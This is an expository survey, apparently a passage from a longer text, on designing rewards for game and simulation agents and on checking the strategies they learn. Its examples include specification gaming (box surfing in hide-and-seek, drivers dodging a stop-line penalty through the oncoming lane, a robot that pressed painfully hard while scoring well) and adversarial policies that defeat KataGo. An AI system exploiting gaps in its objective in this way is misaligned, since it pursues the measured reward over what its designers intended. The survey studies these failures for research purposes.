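The BASALT competitions tested what happens when the designers supply no reward terms. They used Minecraft, a video game in which players explore and build in a world made of blocks. The organisers chose four tasks where people can easily recognise success but a program can't: finding a cave, making a scenic waterfall, building an animal pen in a village, and building a house that suits the village. Each task came with a short description in English and recordings of people doing it.

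*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how people judged the first competition. A judge read the task description, watched videos of two agents attempting the task in the same world, and decided which had done better. A rating system similar to Elo turned thousands of these comparisons into a score for each agent. Teams could use any method, including scripts.

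The 2021 winner, KAIROS, combined scripts with learning. It learned to navigate from recordings of humans and used a classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled images to recognise features such as caves and water. It then followed hand-written rules to choose what to do next. In the cave task, for example, a script ended the attempt when the classifier detected with high confidence that the agent was inside a cave.

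The third-placed team, NotYourRL, also tried learning a reward from comparisons. Its network predicted the preferred clip more than 80 per cent of the time, but training on the network's output didn't visibly improve the agent, so the team submitted a version that only imitated people. The problem was probably that, to save time, the team had labelled the comparisons by rule, always preferring human clips to the agent's and later clips to earlier ones. The network could have learned to tell people from agents without learning what makes a good waterfall.

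In 2022, 63 teams entered. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, give these average scores:

| Entry | Main method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two expert humans | – | 2.43 |
| GoUp (winner) | Scripts with learned movement and object detection | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second) | Copying actions from similar recorded situations | 0.13 |
| Organisers' baseline | Imitating recordings | −0.32 |
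| KAIROS | Imitation plus a reward learned from comparisons | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Imitation plus a reward learned from comparisons | −0.38 |
| Random actions | – | −1.35 |

The two teams that learned rewards from comparisons scored slightly below an agent that only imitated people. This is weak evidence against the approach, because the rules allowed at most ten hours of human feedback and four days of training for all four tasks. KABasalt also had trouble making its software components work together. But the results show that a hybrid of scripts and learning can win even when the organisers design the tasks to favour learning from feedback. B-Human similarly won at robot football with scripted tactics and learned movement.

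### Reward functions written by language models

Large language models can write computer code from a description in ordinary language, so designers can ask one for a reward function. *Eureka* (2023) turned this into a loop that automates the usual trial and error:

1. The language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, then writes a batch of reward functions.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a separate policy on each one.
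3. The system scores each policy on the task and keeps the reward function behind the best.
4. The language model receives that function, with a summary of how each reward term changed during training, and writes a revised batch.

Eureka's rewards matched or beat human-written ones on every task in one set of robotics problems and on 15 of 20 tasks in a set about hand dexterity. However, Eureka needs a score to choose the best reward. For a football team, that score could be the win rate, which would select for winning but not for style of play.

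In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) replaced the score with a second model's judgement. They aimed to train a driver as good as GT Sophy, a racing agent that had beaten top human players after training on a reward that experts had refined over a long time. They gave the language model a deliberately vague description of the goal and a list of the variables available in the game, and it wrote reward functions as weighted sums of simpler terms.

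Training a driver like GT Sophy takes about ten days, so the researchers limited each trial to a fifth of the usual training. They used the trajectory alignment coefficient to discard reward functions that did not match choices from earlier rounds. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, compared every pair of trained drivers using video and driving data. The Bradley-Terry model turned these choices into a ranking, and a person watched the top-ranked driver and wrote comments for the next round.

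The resulting drivers were competitive with GT Sophy, and the system could also produce new driving behaviour from written instructions. This is a strong result because racing requires etiquette as well as speed. However, the main test used only one car on one track, and one of the researchers gave all the human feedback. Some of the detailed comparisons covered only the best five of ten runs for each method, so they don't show how badly agents from failed runs typically drive.

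### Comparing the methods

Many variants of Eureka followed, but they used different tasks, language models and training set-ups, so their results were hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at the University of Edinburgh and the AI company Anthropic, introduced a shared test called BIRD. The researchers ran six published methods on up to 21 simulated robot tasks and used one language model, Claude Opus 5, to write every reward. Five methods trained 40 policies per search, and the sixth trained four.

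REvolve, a method that keeps several groups of reward functions and combines them, did best overall. None of the other five methods was consistently better than the rest. The method that trained only four policies did worse, but by less than you would expect from the difference in compute.

The researchers also tested 30 separate design choices, such as giving the language model tips on reward design or showing it the simulator's code. Only four clearly helped:

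- keeping the version of the policy that earned the most under its own reward during training, instead of the last version
- summarising the feedback to the language model
- ranking reward functions by success at the task
- showing the language model the last four turns of its work

If none of the 30 choices had any effect, about one would still appear to be an improvement by chance at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, so at least some of these four improvements are probably real. Adding a few simple choices to one existing method produced two new versions that ranked first and second overall.

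On seven of ten robot-arm tasks, revising reward functions over several rounds with feedback worked only about as well as writing 16 at once. Later rounds mostly adjusted weights in the reward functions and generally didn't bring them closer to the ones that came with the tasks. Closeness to those rewards didn't predict success, since quite different reward functions can train equally successful policies.

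Two of the authors then rated 257 clips of trained robots for how fully the robot completed the task. The table compares their ratings with the benchmark's scores for the same clips, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A rank correlation of 1 means the ratings and scores put the clips in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Tasks | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
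|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm moving objects | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Simple simulated bodies | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Robot helping a patient | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Humanoid walking and crawling | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two low correlations seem to have different causes. In the patient-care tasks, people gave higher scores than the benchmark, partly because they often couldn't see whether the tool was touching the patient. One robot that scored well at scratching an itch pressed hard enough to cause severe pain. In the humanoid tasks, the benchmark gave higher scores than people because it rewarded upright, forward movement that the raters didn't consider walking.

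Nine of the 67 humanoid clips earned more than three quarters of the benchmark's target reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, both of them authors, so people in general might judge the clips differently. Most viewers would probably agree that frantic flailing looks unnatural, but subtler cases are less clear. Across all tasks, the correlation between the two raters was 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness.

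Using a vision-language model as the judge didn't solve the problem. For poor policies, its ratings were about as close to the benchmark as people's, but for high-scoring policies its average error was about 0.42, compared with about 0.23 for people. Such a judge would therefore become less useful for distinguishing good play from very good play as a team improves.

### Judging team play

In *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied vision models to 11-a-side matches in Google Research Football. Teams trained only on goals behaved oddly, with one player dribbling towards goal while the others gathered in a corner or ran to the sideline.

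The researchers converted each moment of the match into a tactical diagram, with coloured circles for the players, lines through each row of the formation and shading over the area the team covered. They compared the diagram with a sentence such as "The blue team is performing a coordinated attack" using CLIP, a model that turns images and text into lists of numbers. CLIP produces similar lists for pictures and sentences with similar meanings, so the researchers used the similarity between the diagram's list and the sentence's list as the potential in potential-based shaping.

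If the similarity rises from 0.20 to 0.24 in one step, the team earns

0.5 × (0.995 × 0.24 − 0.20) ≈ 0.019

where 0.5 is the weight on the shaping and 0.995 is the discount factor. A goal earns 1. Every 50 rounds of training, a larger vision-language model reviewed a replay and the training records, and chose the next sentence from a list of seven. The sentences covered attack, defence, passing, dribbling, formation, the ball's position and overall advantage.

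Against the hardest built-in opponent, this team finished with a higher win rate than teams trained by three standard methods. It also beat a team whose potential came from 2018 World Cup data on how often possession in each part of the pitch led to a goal. That potential ignored where teammates stood, which may be why the diagrams worked better. When the researchers used a single sentence throughout, the team played in the style it described. For example, a sentence about attacking led to more shots.

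This kind of shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, so a perfect learner wouldn't give up any wins to keep the formation a sentence describes. The actual learners weren't perfect, and doubling the weight to 1 reduced the win rate.

The evidence that the play became more humanlike is also limited. Ma, Wang and colleagues compared statistics such as shots and completed passes and described one good attacking move, but they did not ask people to rate the matches. A stronger team will usually shoot and pass more successfully whether or not it plays like people.

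What a judge can assess depends on how much of the match it sees:

| What the judge sees | What it can assess | What it can't assess |
|---|---|---|
| One tactical diagram | Formation, spacing, position of the ball | Speed, direction, how the players move their bodies |
| A clip of one or two seconds | A kick, a turn, a fall | Whether the move led to anything |
| 20 frames from a five-minute match | The general pattern of play | Most individual passes |
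| The whole match | The result and repeated habits | How much each decision contributed |

A single diagram can't reliably show whether a team is passing, since a ball between two players may be a pass or a loose ball. The BIRD judges saw 20 evenly spaced frames per attempt, which would be one every 15 seconds in a five-minute match. Longer clips give more context, but Christiano and colleagues found that they provide less information per frame, and people take longer to watch them.

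In a simulator, designers can give the judge exact speeds, contact forces and positions, as *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* recommends for quantities that are hard to see. Intentions are harder to judge. When a ball reaches a teammate, neither a person nor a model can tell from the clip alone whether the kicker took the teammate's position into account. Liu and colleagues could test this only by moving the teammate to the other wing and checking whether the kick changed.

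## Checking strategies that nobody specified

When B-Human's robots make a bad pass, the designers can compare it with the rule they wrote and work out whether the rule or the robot was at fault. A learned strategy can't be checked this way because nobody wrote rules for it. The designers know the reward, the opponents and the results, but winning shows only that the strategy beats those opponents under the simulator's rules. It may still exploit a flaw in the simulator, fail against an unusual opponent or make the agent a bad partner for a person.

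### Winning through gaps in the rules

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator at OpenAI. One to three hiders and one to three seekers share an area with boxes and ramps, which they can drag or lock in place. For the first 40 per cent of each game, the seekers can't move and nobody earns reward. After that, each hider earns +1 per step if the whole team is out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers earn the opposite. Nobody earns anything for using the objects, but the teams developed six stages of play:

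| Games played | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| About 100 million | Seekers climb into the shelters using ramps |
| About 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the area |
| About 380 million | Seekers ride on top of boxes to the shelters |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

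The researchers had expected locking the ramps to be the last stage. But the seekers learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box, hold the box and push themselves along with it. This "box surfing" works because the simulator, unlike real physics, lets agents apply a force to themselves even when they aren't touching the ground.

Even this simple objective needed an extra rule, a penalty of 10 for agents that went too far outside an 18-metre square. The designers report hiders running away from the play area while shielding themselves with boxes.

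Even a rule written into the reward can also leave a gap. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained simulated drivers by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Drivers lost reward for crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. Some drivers avoided the penalty by going round the line in the oncoming lane.

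The researchers tested the drivers in another simulator, CARLA, and inspected 110 red-light violations. They attributed about 16 per cent to this trick. The other 84 per cent came from a difference between the simulators, because CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but isn't fully inside the junction when the light turns red. Counting every violation as specification gaming would have made it look about six times as common as it was.

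An earlier system, Gigaflow, very rarely ran red lights, although Sisask and colleagues believe it had a similar penalty. Training may not find a gap in the reward, so a test that reveals no problem doesn't guarantee that there is no gap.

### Strong players that lose to weak ones

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, looked for weaknesses in the simulated athletes that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play. They froze a trained policy, called the victim, and used reinforcement learning to train a new opponent, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary needed less than 3 per cent as many training steps as the victim had.

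In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker never stood up, but it won 86 per cent of matches by lying on the ground in a contorted position. To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner:

| What the runner observes | Normal blocker wins | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| The blocker's real position | 47% | 86% |
| A fixed, false position | 78% | 1% |

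Hiding the blocker from the runner made the runner worse against a normal opponent but almost unbeatable against the adversary. The adversary was therefore winning because its posture affected the runner's policy, not because it got in the way. A blocker that went limp won less than 1 per cent of matches, so an unfamiliar sight alone wasn't enough to beat the runner.

The victims were far below human level, so their weakness might have reflected poor play in general. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), using KataGo, a Go program trained by self-play and much stronger than any human. Their adversary loses to amateurs but won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. Human experts learned this strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

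Even when KataGo searched further ahead, examining ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72 per cent of games. Earlier in the project, the researchers had blocked a different attack, which tricked KataGo into ending the game too soon. They discovered the ring attack by training a new adversary against the repaired version.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first added positions from the ring attack to KataGo's training. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary, but the adversary won 92 per cent of games after it was trained further. This further training took 8 per cent as much computation as the defence.

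The second defence alternated between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds. A new adversary then won 81 per cent of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it examined 4,096. Another adversary, which had trained throughout the nine rounds, won 42 per cent even when the defender examined 65,536. The third defence replaced KataGo's neural network with one of a different type, and a retrained adversary won 78 per cent of games against it.

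These defences increased the computation needed for an attack but didn't remove the weakness. Defending against one known attack takes little computation, but in the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is part of the cause, because a program that plays only opponents like itself gains little by exploring unusual positions. They suggest that training against a more varied population might help, but they didn't test this.

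Testing a football team only against a fixed set of held-out opponents could miss such a weakness. A tougher test is to freeze the team, train an opponent to beat it, and report how much training the opponent needed. In a real competition, an opponent usually couldn't practise millions of times against a copy of the team, so the test can show that a weakness exists but not how likely opponents are to exploit it. Still, the Go experts show that people can use a weakness found this way.

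### Partners who are not copies

Researchers often use Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and serve soup in a cramped kitchen, to study how agents cooperate with people. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the players can block each other unless both go round the same way. Two copies of one agent can settle on a direction in training, but a person who then plays with the agent has no way of knowing which direction that was.

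*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) found that agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves. With a model trained to imitate people, they did significantly worse than agents designed to play with that model. The pattern was the same with real people, but weaker, so the imitation model was a useful stand-in for people, although it made the problem look larger than it was.

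In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four agents in a ring-shaped kitchen. The researchers looked at moments when different conventions called for different actions. The convention learned by ordinary self-play was the best match for only half of them. Only the agent trained to handle several conventions scored higher with people than an expert human partner did. With 25 people and a p-value of 0.045, this is suggestive evidence that the agent was better than the expert.

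Besides conventions, another difficulty is that a person may want something other than the highest score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is quicker to make than tomato soup. An agent had trained with a variety of self-play partners, all of which made onion soup because it scored highest. When a person tried to make tomato soup, the agent spoiled it. More such partners wouldn't have helped, because any partner trained only on the score would also have made onion soup.

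Cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs, is the easiest way to check for private conventions. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) used it across five kitchens, then paired the agents with imitation models and finally with 73 people. Each step takes more effort but gives better evidence of how the agents play with humans. An agent that fails with another agent trained in the same way is unlikely to be ready for people, but one that passes could still play badly with them.

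### Putting unwritten norms back

Human drivers also rely on conventions, and a mistake can injure someone. A driving agent trained only to reach its destination safely could learn to drive backwards or on the wrong side of the road, as Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*.

One remedy is to write the norms into the reward, but the size of each penalty matters. In the Tartu study, reaching a waypoint earned 0.25 and hitting another vehicle incurred a penalty of C × (1 + 0.1v), where v is the speed in metres per second. At 10 metres per second, the penalty is 2C. With C = 0.1, that is 0.2, so a driver that gains one extra waypoint by causing a collision still gains reward overall. With C = 1, the penalty is 2, and risking a collision for one waypoint raises the expected reward only if the chance of hitting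 someone is below 12.5 per cent. Sisask and colleagues varied C between drivers so that training included both reckless and careful ones.

Racing makes this balance harder because a driver has to compete for space without causing crashes. Muslimani and colleagues' Gran Turismo drivers are aggressive when the collision penalty is very small and timid when it is very large.

Agents can learn some norms without a specific reward for them. The Tartu drivers had no penalty for ignoring stop signs, and the researchers watched 117 violations in CARLA. In 62 per cent, the driver had nobody to give way to. In another 24 per cent, it gave way but stopped before or after the sign. In the remaining 14 per cent, it drove on and created danger. The drivers had partly learned the purpose of stop signs, which is to prevent collisions at junctions, but not the rule that they must stop even when the junction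 is empty.

A designer can instead use recordings of human behaviour to supply norms that are hard to write down. Cornelisse and colleagues gave their self-play drivers a reward of +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They also trained a separate policy to imitate a small amount of recorded human driving, and penalised each self-play driver by the KL divergence of its action probabilities from the imitator's.

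Suppose the imitator waits at a narrow gap with probability 0.8 and goes with probability 0.2. A driver that waits only 10 per cent of the time has a divergence of 0.8 × log(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. If the driver waits half the time, the divergence falls to about 0.19, so it measures this difference without anyone having to write a rule about gaps.

The researchers tested the drivers in 10,000 new situations among recorded human traffic:

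| Human driving used | Trips without a collision or leaving the road | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 94.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 96.8% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 97.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

With 30 minutes of human driving, at-fault collisions fell by two thirds, but drivers left the road about twice as often. The overall success rate hardly changed, so a designer who looked only at that number would have missed both effects.

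The recorded cars also kept to their original paths even if the new driver was in the way, so the researchers counted at-fault collisions separately. The test is good evidence that a little human data helps a driver fit in with what people did, but it doesn't show how people would respond to that driver.

### Searching for situations that go wrong

Full matches are a slow way to find rare mistakes, because a strong team may seldom get into the situations it handles badly. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) searched for such situations directly, testing TiZero, the team that had learned 11-a-side football through self-play.

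Their method starts play from a chosen arrangement of the ball and players and lets it run for 128 steps. A weaker team, such as an early version of TiZero or a built-in opponent, plays against TiZero from that arrangement. TiZero then takes the weaker team's place and plays against itself. A goal counts as 1 and conceding as −1, and the score for the arrangement is

weaker team's average result − TiZero's average result in the same place

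If the weaker team scores in three of four attempts and TiZero in one, with no goals conceded, the arrangement's score is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The search then moves the players and ball slightly and tries again. It keeps the highest-scoring arrangement for each of 160 areas of the pitch and each of 51 weaker teams.

TiZero did slightly better than the weaker teams from random arrangements, but the weaker teams scored against it about 70 per cent of the time from the arrangements that the search selected. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot from narrow angles when it could have moved closer to the centre, and sometimes shot into its own goal. It also always sprinted and tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, so an opponent could walk past three defenders.

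The 70 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often TiZero fails in normal matches. The search kept the worst of many arrangements, judged each on only four attempts, and could place players where they would never end up in a match. But some of the faults can occur without a strange arrangement. Any opponent can choose to walk with the ball, so a designer should take that weakness more seriously than an own goal from an unlikely position.

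### Why one rating is not enough

Baker and colleagues explain why the usual measures can't show what a team has learned. Reward can mislead because it depends on both sides. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to stop box surfing, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock every box. An Elo rating can show improvement, but not whether it came from a new strategy or better execution of an old one. Measures of behaviour, such as how far boxes moved, helped to identify the stages of hide-and-seek, but they were still ambiguous because total distance doesn't show which way a box went.

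"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" tested its hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks, such as putting boxes on marked sites. Practice at hide-and-seek helped slightly on three of them. On a task that required building a shelter, the hide-and-seek agents learned slightly more slowly than untrained ones, despite having built shelters in the game. Winning behaviour therefore doesn't show that an agent has a skill it can use in other tasks.

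Ding evaluated the badminton agents in ShuttleArena with several checks, starting with a table of results between 30 versions saved at regular intervals during training. The table shows that some later versions had trouble with older styles, which a single rating per version would hide.

The next check started the shuttle, the player and the opponent in the same places each time and changed only the version of the player, so a different choice of shot had to come from a change in the policy. In one set of tests, the player hit from the back of the court. If the opponent was out of position or moving the wrong way, fast, deep shots became more likely. If the opponent was already waiting at the back, the player chose more soft, short shots. This is direct evidence that the player's tactics respond to the opponent, which a rating can't provide.

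Ding also changed the simulator after training, without letting the players adapt. The table shows how often a fully trained version beat one from halfway through training, and how often players that chose their own position between shots beat players that always returned to the centre. Each figure comes from 1,000 rallies.

| Change to the simulator | Full training beats half | Own position beats centre |
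|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 79% |
| 20% less air resistance | 54% | 75% |
| 20% more air resistance | 78% | 76% |
| Players 15% slower | 70% | 81% |
| Reactions 0.05 seconds slower | 60% | 74% |

Winning 87 per cent of rallies corresponds to an Elo lead of about 320 points, and winning 54 per cent to a lead of about 30. Most of the advantage from the second half of training therefore disappeared when the air resistance changed. One likely reason is that the stronger version's shots depended on exact distances. Ding found that a high shot that normally landed 0.74 metres inside the back line flew 1.69 metres past it with less air resistance.

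The advantage of choosing a position hardly changed, so that part of the strategy seems to depend less on the details of the simulator. The original rating doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of improvement. Players could probably relearn their distances by training under the new conditions, but a designer who wants to use the policy on a real court needs to know which parts would carry over.

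Finally, Ding's agents and professional players landed their shots in broadly similar parts of the court, though the agents favoured the sidelines more. Similarity to people is reassuring but doesn't prove that agents play well, and a difference isn't necessarily a fault.

### Discoveries or missing instructions?

One of the main reasons to leave strategy unspecified is that agents may find strategies the designers didn't expect. OpenAI says it didn't know its hide-and-seek simulator supported some of the strategies the agents found. If the designers had rewarded only the tactics they could think of, the agents would have had less incentive to find others. Baker and colleagues see the six stages as evidence that competition under simple rules can keep producing new skills.

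The same surprises can show that the objective left something out. Baker and colleagues present box surfing as a new stage of strategy, but later list it among the agents' exploits of small inaccuracies in the simulator. Both descriptions are fair, since box surfing is a clever move in that game but useless for teaching a robot to move boxes. Whether it counts as a fault depends on what the designer wants the simulator for.

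A designer can start by checking whether the behaviour earns more of the stated objective. The own goals TiZero scores don't earn more, so they are failures of learning that changing the reward wouldn't necessarily fix. Driving round a stop line does earn more, so the drivers learned correctly from a faulty reward.

If the behaviour does help, the designer can correct the suspected flaw, retrain and see whether the behaviour returns. Seekers that could push only while touching the ground would presumably stop surfing but still climb ramps. In badminton, adding realistic errors to each stroke would show whether aiming at the sidelines is a good tactic or works only with perfect control. Ding's tests changed the simulator without retraining, so they show which strategies are fragile but not which ones players would choose under the corrected rules.

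It also helps if a different kind of agent finds the same strategy. *AgentGarten* (2026) returned to hide-and-seek with one hider and one seeker, both controlled by a pretrained model that could reason about past games and revise its approach. They reached tool-use milestones similar to those of the original agents. This suggests that the strategies come from the game rather than from one learning algorithm, although the pretrained model may have been trained on accounts of the 2019 experiment. Even independent rediscovery wouldn't show that a strategy is legitimate, since two agents can find the same flaw.

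Experiments can't settle some cases. A football team might learn to waste time when it is ahead, which works both in simulation and on a real pitch. If the designer, having seen this, still accepts "win the match" as a full statement of what the team should do, the strategy is a discovery. If not, the objective omitted something that was hard to foresee before training, and the designer can add a rule, a penalty or examples of fair play. The new objective then needs the same checks, because the team may learn to exploit the correction.
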